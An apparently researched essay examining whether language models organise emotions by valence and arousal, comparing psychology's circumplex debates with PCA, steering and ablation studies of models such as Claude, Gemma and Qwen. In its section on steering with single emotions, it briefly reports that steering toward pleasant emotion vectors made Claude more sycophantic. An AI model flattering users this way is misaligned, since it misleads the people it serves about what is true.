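In Gemma, emotions with similar valence can have very different scores on PC2. Playful and serene are both pleasant but lie at opposite ends of PC2, as do outraged and depressed, which are both unpleasant. An arch alone could not produce this pattern, because a single curve over the valence axis would give emotions with similar valence similar PC2 scores. An arch may still contribute to PC2, and regressing PC2 on the square of PC1 would show how much, but it is not the main source of the arousal axis in Gemma.

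Evenly spaced items on a true circle would also produce waves, but PC1 and PC2 would be a sine and a cosine of the same wavelength, with equal shares of the variance. In Claude and Gemma, PC1 has nearly twice the share of PC2. This doesn't rule out a circle, because emotions bunched together on some parts of it would also give unequal shares.

An arch is much harder to rule out with six or seven conditions, because few of them have similar scores on PC1. In Usman's map, for example, a PC2 that separated the mildest and harshest tones from those in between might reflect only the order of the tones along PC1.

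An arch is most plausible in Choi and Weber's study. They measure distance by classifier accuracy, which can't go above 100%, so it compresses large distances just as the formula for the House votes does. Their maps are V-shaped, as one would expect if valence were the only dimension. The maps could then match human ratings of arousal only because people rate intense feelings, both pleasant and unpleasant, as more arousing than neutral ones. Comparing emotions of equal valence, such as anger and sadness, would show whether the maps contain anything more about arousal. Until someone makes that comparison, the study is weaker support for an arousal axis than the match with human ratings suggests.

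## What psychology's dispute over the circumplex implies

A match with human norms is only as informative as the norms, and psychologists have never fully agreed that valence and arousal are the right scales for human emotion. They disagree about where to draw the axes, whether pleasant and unpleasant feelings are opposites, how many dimensions emotion has, and whether emotions form a circle. Each disagreement limits what researchers can conclude about a language model from a high correlation with those norms.

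### Four ways to scale 28 adjectives

Before 1980, most psychologists who analysed people's reports of their moods concluded that affect consists of six to twelve separate factors, such as sadness, anxiety and anger. Harold Schlosberg had proposed a circle instead in 1952, after studying the errors people make when they sort facial expressions into categories. Two years later Louis Guttman introduced the circumplex, a statistical model for any set of variables with a circular order. Russell (1980) tested the idea of a circle in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, scaling 28 adjectives in four ways. He predicted that eight concepts would fall 45° apart, starting with pleasure at 0° and continuing through excitement, arousal, distress, misery, depression, sleepiness and contentment.

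In the first test, 36 students sorted the adjectives into those eight categories, then arranged the categories in a circle with similar feelings side by side and opposite ones facing each other. Ten of the students produced exactly the predicted circle, one of 2,520 possible arrangements (ignoring rotations and mirror images). From the sorting, Russell calculated an angle for each adjective, such as 8° for happy, 49° for excited, 93° for tense, 189° for miserable, 268° for tired and 316° for calm.

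For the second test, 34 students who had never taken a psychology course grouped the adjectives by similarity, and multidimensional scaling turned the groupings into a map. Adding a second dimension reduced the map's misfit from 0.288 to 0.073, but adding a third reduced it only to 0.053. The third map came from ratings of each adjective for pleasure and arousal. Each of the three maps accounted for 94% or 95% of the variance in each of the others.

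The fourth test measured feelings instead of meanings by having 343 students rate how accurately each adjective described their mood that day. The first two principal components again arranged the adjectives in a rough circle. They explained 45.8% of the variance, and the next three added 13.1%.

The design of the first test partly determined its result, because the students had to use categories that Russell had chosen and put them in a circle. The second test avoids this problem, so it is better evidence. But all four tests used essentially the same 28 adjectives, so their agreement shows only that the structure does not depend on the method.

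In Claude and Gemma, the first two components explain about 41% and 40% of the variance, slightly below Russell's 45.8%. Russell could attribute some of the remaining variance to people's unreliable answers to single adjectives. But the models' vectors contain little random error, so most of the variance outside these two components is probably real.

### The same plane with different axes

In 1985, David Watson and Auke Tellegen reanalysed studies of self-reported mood and found the same plane, but drew their axes at 45 degrees to Russell's. They called one Positive Affect (pleasant and activated) and the other Negative Affect (unpleasant and activated). Much of the difference comes from rotation, a routine step in the analysis. Psychologists who leave their components unrotated tend to get pleasantness and arousal. Watson and Tellegen used a varimax rotation, which turns the axes until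 each variable lies close to one of them. Model studies usually report unrotated components, so they favour Russell's axes by default.

If x is pleasantness and y is activation, the rotated axes are

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (y − x)/√2.

Rotating the axes from (x, y) to (u, v) leaves u² + v² = x² + y², so the plane explains the same variance. Russell had already called such rotations "complementary, not contradictory".

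Feldman Barrett and Russell (1998), in *Independence and Bipolarity in the Structure of Current Affect*, compared valence and activation with Watson and Tellegen's Positive and Negative Affect axes, using separate questionnaires for each pair with 316 students. Valence and activation explained 81% of the variance in the Positive Affect axis and 90% in the Negative Affect axis. In the reverse analysis, the Watson–Tellegen axes explained 87% of the variance in valence and 82% in activation. The researchers concluded that they could not choose between the two pairs on fit alone. The pairs are not exact rotations of each other, because the Watson–Tellegen axes were about 115 degrees apart instead of 90. Yik, Russell and Barrett (1999), in *Structure of self-reported current affect*, also found a very large but imperfect overlap among four rival sets of dimensions.

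PCA doesn't settle the matter for models, because the pair of axes it returns depends on the list of emotions. For example, if a model represents eight emotions at Russell's eight angles, all equally far from the centre, leaving two opposite emotions off the list is enough to determine PC1.

| Emotions left out | PC1 | Variance shares of PC1 and PC2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | any direction in the plane | 50% and 50% |
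| Arousal and sleepiness | misery to pleasure | 67% and 33% |
| Excitement and depression | distress to contentment | 67% and 33% |
| Distress and contentment | depression to excitement | 67% and 33% |
| Pleasure and misery | sleepiness to arousal | 67% and 33% |

The model is the same in every row. In the last four rows, PC1 explains twice as much variance as PC2, as it does in Gemma. Lists of emotions may well have few words near the poles of arousal and sleepiness. Feldman Barrett and Russell note that some theorists do not count states of pure activation as emotions. Valence could therefore be PC1 in Claude and Gemma partly because the list contains few words like "alert" and "drowsy". Repeating the PCA on words whose normed ratings are evenly spaced around the circle would show how much of valence's lead remains.

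Psychologists who prefer one pair of axes appeal to evidence from outside the plane. In *The Two General Activation Systems of Affect*, Watson, Wiese and colleagues (1999) renamed their axes Positive and Negative Activation and argued that they are the subjective side of two biological systems, one for approach and one for withdrawal. Outside evidence can also point to an axis that neither side proposed. In *On the relationship between circumplexes*, Yik and Russell (2004) compared the circle of feelings with a circle of interpersonal traits. The two overlap along a single axis, close to extraversion. On the circle of feelings, this axis lies at 35°, nearer to Positive Activation at 45° than to pleasure at 0°. For a language model, the obvious outside evidence is its behaviour.

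### Are happy and sad opposites?

Positive and Negative Affect are nearly uncorrelated on Watson and Tellegen's questionnaire. Feldman Barrett and Russell show that the scales' names are misleading, so this doesn't mean that happiness and sadness are independent. The positive scale includes "excited" and "alert" but not "happy", and the negative scale includes "nervous" and "scared" but not "sad". The scales therefore measure roughly activation plus pleasantness and activation minus pleasantness. If pleasantness and activation are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the sum and the difference are uncorrelated too, even though pleasant and unpleasant are perfect opposites. A researcher can get any correlation from −1 to 1 by choosing words from different parts of the circle.

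Measurement error makes opposites look less opposed too. If two scales have reliabilities R₁ and R₂ (the share of each scale's variance that is not random error), then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂).

Feldman Barrett and Russell measured pleasant and unpleasant feelings in several question formats to estimate and remove measurement error. In a sample of 225 students, the average correlation between pleasant and unpleasant feelings was −0.78 before the correction and −0.93 after it. The correlation between activation and deactivation went from −0.54 to −0.79. Results were similar in another sample of 316 students.

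By the end of the 1990s, most of the disputants accepted that happy and sad are opposites, but Rafaeli and Revelle disagreed in *A premature consensus* (2006). In mood questionnaires from 3,896 students, "happy" and "sad" correlated at only −0.23, and 15 other words had stronger negative correlations with "happy" than "sad" did. A factor analysis put the two words about 120 degrees apart instead of 180. When Rafaeli and Revelle grouped similar words and corrected for measurement error, the correlation between the positive and negative groups was still only −0.36.

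The defenders' best reply, made by Russell and Carroll (1999) in *On the bipolarity of positive and negative affect*, is that the correlation a bipolar theory predicts depends on the response format. Suppose mood is a single normally distributed quantity, and people report only its positive part as happiness and its negative part as sadness. Everyone who is at all happy then reports zero sadness, and the correlation is −0.47 instead of −1. This corresponds to an angle of 118 degrees, which is close to 120. But "active" and "inactive" came out as opposites on the same questionnaire, and Rafaeli and Revelle recovered the correct structure from simulated data with similar defects. The response format may therefore explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

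PCA causes a similar problem in language models, even though their activations have no answer scale. Suppose pleasant stories move the activations along a direction P, and unpleasant stories move them equally far along a direction N at right angles to P. This model has two independent features and no bipolar valence axis. If half of the stories are of each kind, subtracting the overall mean leaves (P − N)/2 for the pleasant group and (N − P)/2 for the unpleasant one. These two vectors have a cosine of −1, and PCA returns an axis that runs from unpleasant to pleasant. The negative cosine between joy and sadness in Claude is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the two as opposites, and so is a PC1 with pleasant and unpleasant ends.

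If both groups were measured from a precise average over neutral texts, the cosine between them would be near 0 for independent features and near −1 for opposites. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* subtracted an average over neutral comments, so the cosines between its vectors before the PCA could show which is the case.

### More dimensions than two

Fontaine and colleagues (2007), in *The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional*, described emotion words in three languages by 144 features. The features covered how people judge events, what happens in their bodies, how they express an emotion, what they feel like doing, what the emotion feels like and how they try to control it. The researchers needed four dimensions to represent the similarities among the words. These were, in order of importance, pleasantness, control or potency, arousal and unpredictability.

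Arousal comes third in Fontaine's order, which makes it less odd that Reichman and colleagues interpreted their second component as dominance and placed arousal no higher than fourth. They labeled their components post hoc, so their results can't confirm Fontaine's order, but a model may resemble people just as closely when its second axis isn't arousal.

Long before 2007, Russell argued that dimensions beyond valence and arousal describe the causes and consequences of an emotion, or people's beliefs about them, and not the feeling itself. Dominance, for example, would belong to the situation. This may be a fair way to define affect in people, but it does not help the studies of models. A story about fear consists largely of causes and consequences, and the researchers average the activations over almost all of it. A benchmark based on features of whole emotional episodes therefore seems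 closer to what they measure than one based on feelings alone.

Even Russell's data had structure outside the plane. When he kept five components of the 343 students' moods and rotated them, one consisted of "angry" and "annoyed", and another grouped "afraid" with "alarmed" and "astonished". Anger and fear are both unpleasant and activated, so they lie close together on the circle. Yet they fall into separate families in both Claude and Gemma, so something outside the plane must separate them.

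In 2017, Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner distinguished 27 categories of emotion in people's reports of what they felt while watching 2,185 short videos. The categories were joined by continuous gradients instead of separated by sharp boundaries. This result doesn't strictly contradict the circumplex, because emotions in many categories can still vary along two broad dimensions. Sofroniew and colleagues take much the same view of Claude's emotion vectors. But if it takes 27 categories to describe emotions, valence and arousal only summarize them.

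### Arousal is not independent of valence

The textbook picture puts arousal at right angles to valence, and Russell's pleasure and arousal ratings of the 28 adjectives correlated at only 0.03. But when the 343 students rated their own moods, pleasure and arousal correlated at 0.36, or 0.45 after a correction for measurement error. Russell's explanation was that two qualities can be distinct in meaning and still occur together. If people are bored more often than angry, and delighted more often than tranquil, pleasure and arousal will be correlated in their moods.

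Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2013), in *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience*, found six relations in a century of literature, including independence, a straight line and a V in which arousal is lowest at neutral valence. They judged that the existing evidence was not enough to decide among them. *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience Varies With Personality and Culture* (2017), from the same group, describes the V as the general pattern but reports large differences between individuals.

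The largest test does not support the V-shaped relation either. *On the relationship between valence and arousal in samples across the globe* (2023) analysed remembered moments from 8,590 people in 33 societies. In the pooled data, arousal rose with pleasant feelings but not with unpleasant ones. Valence explained 5% of the variance in arousal in Finland and 43% in Beijing.

PCA cannot detect a straight-line relation between valence and arousal in a model. It makes scores on PC1 and PC2 uncorrelated, so if the more pleasant emotions on a list are also more activated, PC2 can capture only the part of arousal that is unrelated to PC1. This would weaken the match with human ratings even if the model represented arousal perfectly. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* would have been more informative if it had let the angle between its fitted axes vary and reported that angle.

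### Formal tests of a circle

Acton and Revelle (2004), in *Evaluation of Ten Psychometric Criteria for Circumplex Structure*, report that researchers had most often tested for a circumplex with the "eyeball test", which means plotting the variables and seeing whether they look like a circle. They write that a circle requires that the variables be related, that two dimensions describe them best, that they fill the spaces between the axes, that they be equally far from the centre, and that no rotation of the axes be better than another.

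The last requirement makes it hard to claim both that emotions form a circle and that valence and arousal organise them, because every pair of axes fits a perfect circle equally well. If one pair is better, perhaps because the emotions cluster around it, the arrangement is not a true circle. Watson and colleagues place human mood between clean clusters and an even circle.

Michael Browne published a model in 1992 that makes the circle testable. Each variable i has an angle and a number ζᵢ for how well the circle describes it. The correlation between two variables then depends on the angle d between them:

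rᵢⱼ = ζᵢζⱼ(β₀ + β₁ cos d + β₂ cos 2d + …),

where the weights β are not negative and add up to 1. A researcher can let the angles vary or require equal spacing, and compare how well each version fits. The documentation of circumplex, a package for the statistics language R, gives an example with 1,166 students and a questionnaire about interpersonal problems. With equal spacing and equal ζ, the usual measure of misfit is 0.169, where values above about 0.10 count as poor. With free spacing it falls to 0.098. So even a well-established circumplex can fail the strict version of the test.

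Remington, Fabrigar and Visser (2000), in *Reexamining the circumplex model of affect*, fitted a model designed for circular structure to 47 published correlation matrices of people's feelings. The model usually fit acceptably, and opposite feelings usually had strong negative correlations, but both results varied considerably between studies. In the ten matrices best suited to the test, the positions of the feelings gave the circumplex only mixed support. Yik (2009), in *Studying affect among the Chinese*, cites this reanalysis as strong support for the circumplex, which overstates what the reanalysis's abstract reports. Yik's own results are better evidence for the circumplex, since the main feelings fell close to their predicted angles in a Chinese sample.

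Lawrence Hubert and Phipps Arabie's 1987 test checks whether emotions follow a predicted order around a circle, without using PCA or a model of the correlations. If they do, neighbours should be more similar than emotions two steps apart, which should be more similar than emotions three steps apart, and so on. Eight emotions give 288 such comparisons. The researcher counts how many match the prediction, then repeats the count for every possible relabelling of the emotions. The p-value is the share of relabellings that match at least as many.

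This test suits small studies of models because it can use the cosines between emotion vectors directly. But five emotions have only 12 distinct circular orders, so the p-value can't go below 1/12, or 0.083. The minimum is 1/60 (0.017) with six emotions and 1/360 (0.003) with seven. Researchers have to fix the predicted order in advance, and a low p-value rejects only the hypothesis that the order is random. Emotions arranged on a single line from unpleasant to pleasant, rather than in a circle, would also satisfy many of the test's comparisons.

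Acton and Revelle tried ten other criteria on 384 simulated datasets, half with variables spread around a circle or ellipse and half with variables clustered at the axes. Only five of the ten could detect a property they were designed for. One of these, the Rotation Test, turns the axes a few degrees at a time and records how closely the variables line up with them. The result hardly changes for a circle but changes a lot for clusters, so the test can distinguish between them.

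Another test, the Fisher Test, is the reciprocal of the circularity score from *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. Llama's score of 4.1 becomes 0.24, slightly worse than 0.21, the value at which equal and unequal axes were equally likely in the simulations. Acton and Revelle also found that the Fisher Test cannot distinguish a circle from clusters.

Their cutoffs apply to 64 or 128 variables, so they can't be used for a study of six or seven emotions. For one criterion, the value that almost certainly indicates even spacing rises from 0.01 to 0.35 when the number of variables drops to eight, according to the circumplex documentation. Psychologists therefore often combine methods. For example, *Affect and interpersonal behaviors* (Yik, 2010) applied PCA, Browne's model and the randomisation test to the same data from 655 Chinese participants. Studies of language models seldom use more than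 PCA and a plot.

### What the 1977 norms measure

Sofroniew et al. and Hollowell both used ratings that Albert Mehrabian and James Russell published three years before the circumplex paper. At least 27 people rated each emotion word on six scales for pleasure and six for arousal, each running between two opposites. A third set of ratings covered dominance. With 27 raters, the standard error of a word's average rating is about a fifth of the standard deviation among raters, which is precise enough for this purpose.

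The norms' more serious limit is that raters could answer only on the scales they were given. *Are Valence and Arousal Separable in Emotional Experience* (2015) makes this point about similar norms for photographs, arguing that researchers who select pictures by their valence and arousal ratings have already accepted that model of emotion, whether they say so or not. The same is true of researchers who use word norms to name a component.

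Hollowell's correlations show that the norms give little basis for choosing between Russell's axes and Watson and Tellegen's. The low cross-correlations (−0.13 and −0.02) show that PC1 and PC2 are not blends of valence and arousal. But one can also rotate both the components and the ratings by 45 degrees and compare them again. The last two rows of the table assume that all the scores have the same variance and that, across the 45 words, the two components are uncorrelated with each other, as are the two sets of ratings.

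| Gemma's components | Human ratings | r |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | valence | 0.72 |
| PC2 | arousal | 0.67 |
| PC1 + PC2 | valence + arousal (Positive Activation) | 0.62 |
| PC2 − PC1 | arousal − valence (Negative Activation) | 0.77 |

Both pairs average 0.695, because rotating the two planes together leaves the average unchanged. Negative Activation gives the best single match, but the difference between 0.77 and 0.72 is far too small to mean anything with 45 words. A researcher starting from Watson and Tellegen's theory could have used equally good numbers to report that Gemma organises emotions by Positive and Negative Activation.

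Correlations with two scales also cannot show that two dimensions are enough. They would be the same if the model had 25 more dimensions of emotion, because those would appear in later components, which the comparison leaves out. In Gemma, PC3 explains almost as much variance as PC2. Fontaine and colleagues' results make dominance a natural candidate for PC3, and Russell and Mehrabian's norms already include the dominance ratings needed to check.

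## Does the model use the axes?

A language model could arrange emotions by valence and arousal without using that arrangement to generate text. To test whether the model uses it, researchers steer the model by changing its activations and check whether the output changes. It often does, and some researchers take this as confirmation of the geometry. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, for example, treats its steering results as validation of the plane it found.

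Results of this kind can support three claims. The weakest is that a single emotion vector affects the output, as when adding the vector for "hostile" changes a choice. A stronger claim is that a valence or arousal axis affects the output. The strongest is that the model's later layers work from an emotion's position on these two axes rather than from some other set of directions. Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't establish a stronger one, because a "hostile" vector could change the output of a model that had no valence axis, and a valence axis could change the output of a model in which many other dimensions of emotion mattered just as much.

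### Adding and removing a direction

Steering adds a vector to the activation h while the model runs:

h′ = h + s·v,

where v has length one and s is the strength, usually stated as a fraction of the typical length of h. Ablation removes whatever part of h lies along a direction, or within a subspace. For one direction,

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

In the toy example with four emotions, "joyful" was (7, 4, 5) after centring and scored 9 on PC1. Ablating PC1 subtracts 9 × (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and leaves (1, −2, 2), which is the part along PC2. Steering "joyful" by 3 along PC1 instead gives (9, 6, 6).

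If steering works, later layers respond to changes along v, but the activations may never change that way without steering. Ablation removes only what is already there, so a drop in performance is better evidence that the model normally depends on v. If performance doesn't drop, that proves little, because the model may carry the same information in other directions.

### Steering with single emotions

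Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between activities, such as being trusted with something important or helping to defraud elderly people. They presented every pair of 64 activities in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions, and used the choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as is done for chess players. They also measured the activation of each emotion vector while the model read about each activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the ratings at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

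They then steered with 35 of the emotion vectors, one at a time, on the words describing half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity evenly matched with another before steering would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors, the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with the vector's earlier correlation with preference.

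This is strong evidence that emotion vectors can affect the model's choices. The 0.85 is less specific to emotion, because geometry alone could produce some of it, as with Hollowell's comparison of vectors in ordinary documents. If the preference for an activity is a weighted sum of the activations, w·h, then steering with v changes it in proportion to w·v. If activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between preference and activation along v would also be proportional to w·v, whatever v represented. Comparing these results with those for vectors of other concepts would show how much of the agreement depends on emotion.

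The experiment also doesn't isolate valence. Pleasant emotions raised the ratings and unpleasant ones lowered them, as expected if the model uses a valence axis, but each vector contains everything that distinguishes its emotion from the other 170. Removing the PC1 component from each vector and steering again would show how much of the effect comes from valence. Steering toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made Claude more sycophantic, which is some evidence for the role of valence because these emotions are all pleasant but differ in arousal.

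### Steering along valence and arousal

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* tests the axes more directly. The researchers steered in 12 directions around their fitted plane while the model answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts. They scored the text with VAD-BERT, a program trained on sentences with human ratings, which rates valence and arousal from 1 to 5. These are the changes at the highest strength:

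| Steering toward | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Excited | negligible | +0.50 |
| Calm | negligible | −0.16 |

Valence behaves as an axis should, with nearly equal and opposite effects at its two ends. Arousal does so less clearly, because steering toward pleasant raised arousal as much as steering toward excited did, and steering toward unpleasant raised it too. The researchers attribute this to the V-shaped relation between valence and arousal.

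Each steering effect has a part that depends on the direction of steering and a part that doesn't. Half the difference between the two ends of an axis measures the first, and their average measures the second. For arousal scores, these are 0.33 and +0.17 on the arousal axis, and 0.14 and +0.36 on the valence axis. The arousal axis therefore has a directional effect on arousal, though it is less than half the size of the valence axis's effect on valence (0.74). Both axes also show a rise in arousal that doesn't depend on direction. This rise may come from emotional intensity, as the researchers suggest, or from any strong disturbance of the activations. Scoring text steered along random directions would help distinguish these explanations.

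The researchers fitted both axes to ratings, so the experiment tests directions chosen to match valence and arousal, not PC1 and PC2. The scores come from software, and the researchers say human raters would give stronger validation. Choi and Weber describe a steering test in which human raters would judge the valence of text generated from an emotionally neutral prompt.

A valence direction can also affect a choice made after the steering has stopped. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, had models write short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They ran the finished text through the model again and steered only during the passages about one zone. Then they turned the steering off and asked which zone the model would continue in. The visible text was the same in every condition, so only the model's stored intermediate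 results could carry the effect. Five of the seven models became more likely to choose the steered zone after pleasant steering and less likely to choose it after unpleasant steering, with larger effects at higher strengths. Random directions of equal length had much smaller effects, as did directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow, which were built much like the valence direction.

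The three concept directions make this the best evidence that valence has effects of its own, because random directions carry little meaning that a model could respond to. The axis may not be pure valence, though. Berg and Kaiser's pleasant states were contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity, and their unpleasant ones were distress, frustration, weariness and dread. Most of the pleasant states are calm and most of the unpleasant ones are tense, so the axis probably leans toward what Watson and his colleagues call Negative Activation.

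Berg and Kaiser also compared four training stages of one model, OLMo-2-32B. The valence direction hardly changed between stages, with cosines close to 1. But steering along it barely affected the base model's choices, and the effect appeared mainly during preference training, when developers train a model to favour answers that people or other models prefer. The same geometry can therefore exist whether or not it influences a given behaviour, and PCA would not show the difference.

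### Removing a valence axis

Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, removed the first principal component (PC1) of nine emotion averages at every layer and token, then measured how well sentences from film reviews could still be sorted into positive and negative. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points on average.

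Radwan trained a separate classifier on the unaltered activations and applied it to the altered ones, so these numbers don't show that the models themselves lost the ability to judge sentiment. In Qwen3-8B, the classifier's accuracy fell to 50.5%, about chance. The ablation may have either destroyed the sentiment information or shifted all the sentences to the same side of the classifier's threshold. Retraining the classifier on the altered activations would distinguish the two.

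The models ranked differently under steering than under ablation. Adding the axis shifted the sentiment of generated text in Llama and Mistral models but had no detectable effect in Qwen and Gemma models. Qwen3-8B had the largest loss from ablation but a steering correlation of about zero, so success with one method does not predict success with the other.

### Why the size of the disturbance matters

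Radwan describes his random directions as matched in size, but he matched only the lengths of the direction vectors. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along a direction, which can be large or tiny. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction on average accounts for 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length. A direction found by PCA may account for far more, and removing more of an activation is more likely to do damage, whatever the direction represents.

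*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each of eight emotions (joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust), the researchers averaged a model's activations over Reddit comments with that label, then subtracted the mean of the other seven averages to get the emotion's direction. The eight directions add up to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions. The researchers asked the models whether tweets from the TweetEval collection were positive or negative, and scored the models' own answers by comparing the probabilities of the two words.

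The researchers removed the emotion subspace from one layer and compared the effect with that of removing random seven-dimensional subspaces. An activation's energy here is its squared length.

| 600 tweets | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy removed, emotion subspace | 4.66% | 8.10% |
| Energy removed, random subspace | 0.77% | 0.35% |
| Accuracy lost, emotion subspace | 9.33 points | 9.67 points |
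| Accuracy lost, random subspace | 0.78 points | 0.46 points |
| Excess loss, full removal | 8.55 points | 9.21 points |
| Excess loss, equal energy | 2.39 points | 1.10 points |

Fully removing the emotion subspace disturbed the activations 6 times as much as removing a random one in the smaller model and 23 times as much in the larger. The full-removal results, in which the emotion subspace looks more than ten times as important as a random one, are therefore not a like-for-like comparison. For the last row, Khan and colleagues removed only a fraction β of the emotion part, chosen separately for each tweet so that the energy removed equalled that of a random subspace. The excess loss shrank to 2.39 and 1.10 points, or about 14 and 7 of the 600 tweets.

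The researchers made eight such comparisons, so they applied Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance when there are more tests. All four results on TweetEval remained significant (two per model, with and without deleting the main direction in neutral text). The evidence is firm for the smaller model, where the corrected p-values are 0.002 or lower. For the larger model they are 0.042 and 0.048, and intervals adjusted for eight tests by a second method include zero. On 600 sentences from film reviews, the same kind of removal caused excess losses of only 0.66 and 0.57 points, and no effect was significant after correction. Khan and colleagues call all these results exploratory, partly because they had already inspected the tweets in earlier experiments.

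Energy grows with the square of β, so the figures in the table imply that the matched test removed only about 40% of the emotion part in the smaller model and 20% in the larger. The test therefore measures how sensitive the answers are to a small disturbance in the emotion subspace, not how well the model would do without that subspace. An alternative is to remove the emotion part fully and compare that with removing about 42 random dimensions from the smaller model or 166 from the larger, which would disturb the activations equally. Khan and colleagues recommend controls that reflect how the data are distributed, such as other directions along which activations vary strongly.

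Their steering results show how much one dominant direction can interfere. They built a valence direction from the four pleasant and four unpleasant emotions and measured how far steering with it moved the balance between "positive" and "negative". At first it moved the balance less than the strongest of 50 random directions. In these models, a single direction accounts for over 99% of the variance among neutral texts. Once the researchers removed that dominant direction from the valence direction, steering with the result moved the balance more than all 50 random directions in every test.

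Khan and colleagues also found that a model's activations can contain information that its answers don't reflect, so the model may not fully use a direction that researchers can read from its activations. A classifier that combined the smaller model's answer with the eight emotion scores labelled 92.1% of tweets correctly, compared with 85.9% for the answer alone and 86.9% with random features. On 20,000 Amazon reviews, the gain over the answer alone ranged from −0.30 to +1.58 points.

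The ablation results come from removing a seven-dimensional subspace, not a single axis or plane. On TweetEval, the subspace contains nearly 60% of the squared length of a direction trained to separate positive from negative tweets. The loss may therefore come mainly from valence, which would support a valence axis, but the experiment doesn't isolate valence. It also doesn't test whether the model uses arousal, since sorting tweets into positive and negative doesn't require it.

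### How a direction can steer without being the model's own

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* gives the clearest example of why steering can't identify which direction a model uses. The researchers steered three models with emotion vectors as they processed photographs of faces. In Qwen3-VL, this changed the model's emotion label for 47% of the photographs on average, but its gender label for only 2%. Vectors derived from stories worked about as well as vectors derived from images, even though the two vectors for the same emotion have a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31.

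Both vectors may overlap with a third direction that the model responds to. If each has a cosine of 0.5 with that direction and their remaining parts are orthogonal to each other, their cosine with each other is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The part that steers the model would then account for only a quarter of each vector's squared length. Similarly, PC1 could steer a model well because it overlaps with a representation of something else, such as approval or whether a situation is going well.

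Steering can also make a model sound desperate without any further computation, simply by making desperate-sounding words more likely. When Sofroniew and colleagues passed the "desperate" vector straight to Claude's output stage, it raised the scores of "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt".

Usman's pilot is an extreme case, because he steered the 0.8B model at its last layer, where no later layer can process the added vector. His steering vector was the difference between the pressure and calm tones, not PC1, and he measured the probability of choosing a shortcut on four two-option prompts. In the 2B model, steering toward pressure raised the probability from 51.8% to 58.7%, and steering toward calm lowered it to 44.8%. In the 0.8B model the effects reversed, with pressure lowering it from 15.8% to 11.8% and calm raising it to 27.2%. The shortcut was option B, so a vector that simply favoured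 one letter would appear to change the model's honesty. Sofroniew and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting each pair in both orders. Usman calls his result suggestive at most, and with only four prompts, neither the expected effect nor the reversal is much evidence.

### From an axis to a coordinate system

None of these experiments establishes that the model itself uses valence and arousal as its axes. Steering can't even distinguish these axes from rotated versions of them. If the effects of steering in two directions add up, then steering halfway between pleasant and excited produces text that is both, and steering along Watson and Tellegen's rotated axes would work as smoothly as steering along Russell's.

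One result counts against the strong claim that the model works only from valence and arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with one emotion vector at a time while it completed the sentence "He feels". Each vector made its own emotion word more likely and generally made the other emotion words less likely. With the "angry" vector, Claude described clenched fists and bared teeth, and with "afraid", someone trapped whose body would not respond. Anger and fear have almost the same valence and arousal, so something other than valence and arousal clearly affects the output.

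Evidence that a model uses valence and arousal axes has to come from the parts that do the computing. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) disabled individual parts of Llama 3.2 1B while it identified emotions in text. Accuracy dropped clearly when the researchers disabled attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, at layer 10. Copying activations from one text to another changed the model's answer most often at the same layer. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) pushed each of 56 attention and feed-forward blocks along its own emotion direction and measured how much the final representation moved. Both studies locate where a model processes emotion, but they worked with individual emotions and did not test whether the parts they found respond to valence and arousal.

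## A test that could settle the question

The claim that valence and arousal organise a model's emotions combines at least five claims:

1. A model's average activations for different emotions differ by more than noise.
2. A few directions account for much of the difference, and the same directions reappear in new texts.
3. An axis fixed in advance predicts how people rate emotions that played no part in finding it.
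4. Valence and arousal describe the emotions better than rival sets of dimensions do.
5. The pattern is stronger for emotions than for other kinds of words.

A model could satisfy the first three and fail the last two, so a useful test has to give a separate verdict on each.

A small team could run such a test. Hollowell's replication took about 30 GPU-hours, mostly to run 205,200 stories through Gemma 2 27B. A design with 80 groups of emotions and three control sets needs about 160,000 stories. Running them through three models the size of Gemma 2 27B would take roughly 70 GPU-hours, not counting the controls with untrained weights or the time to generate the stories.

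### Emotions and texts

The team should choose the emotions by a written rule. It could take every word on a published list of emotion words that also has NRC-VAD ratings, group the synonyms, and draw 80 groups at random, 20 from each quarter of the valence-arousal plane. Drawing equally from the quarters guarantees enough calm emotions, which are almost entirely missing from the 27 labels in GoEmotions. But the variance shares of PC1 and PC2 will then partly reflect the sampling rule, so the team shouldn't treat them as results. The 171 words used for Claude and Gemma would probably yield fewer than 80 groups, since "afraid", "scared", "frightened" and "terrified" would all fall into one.

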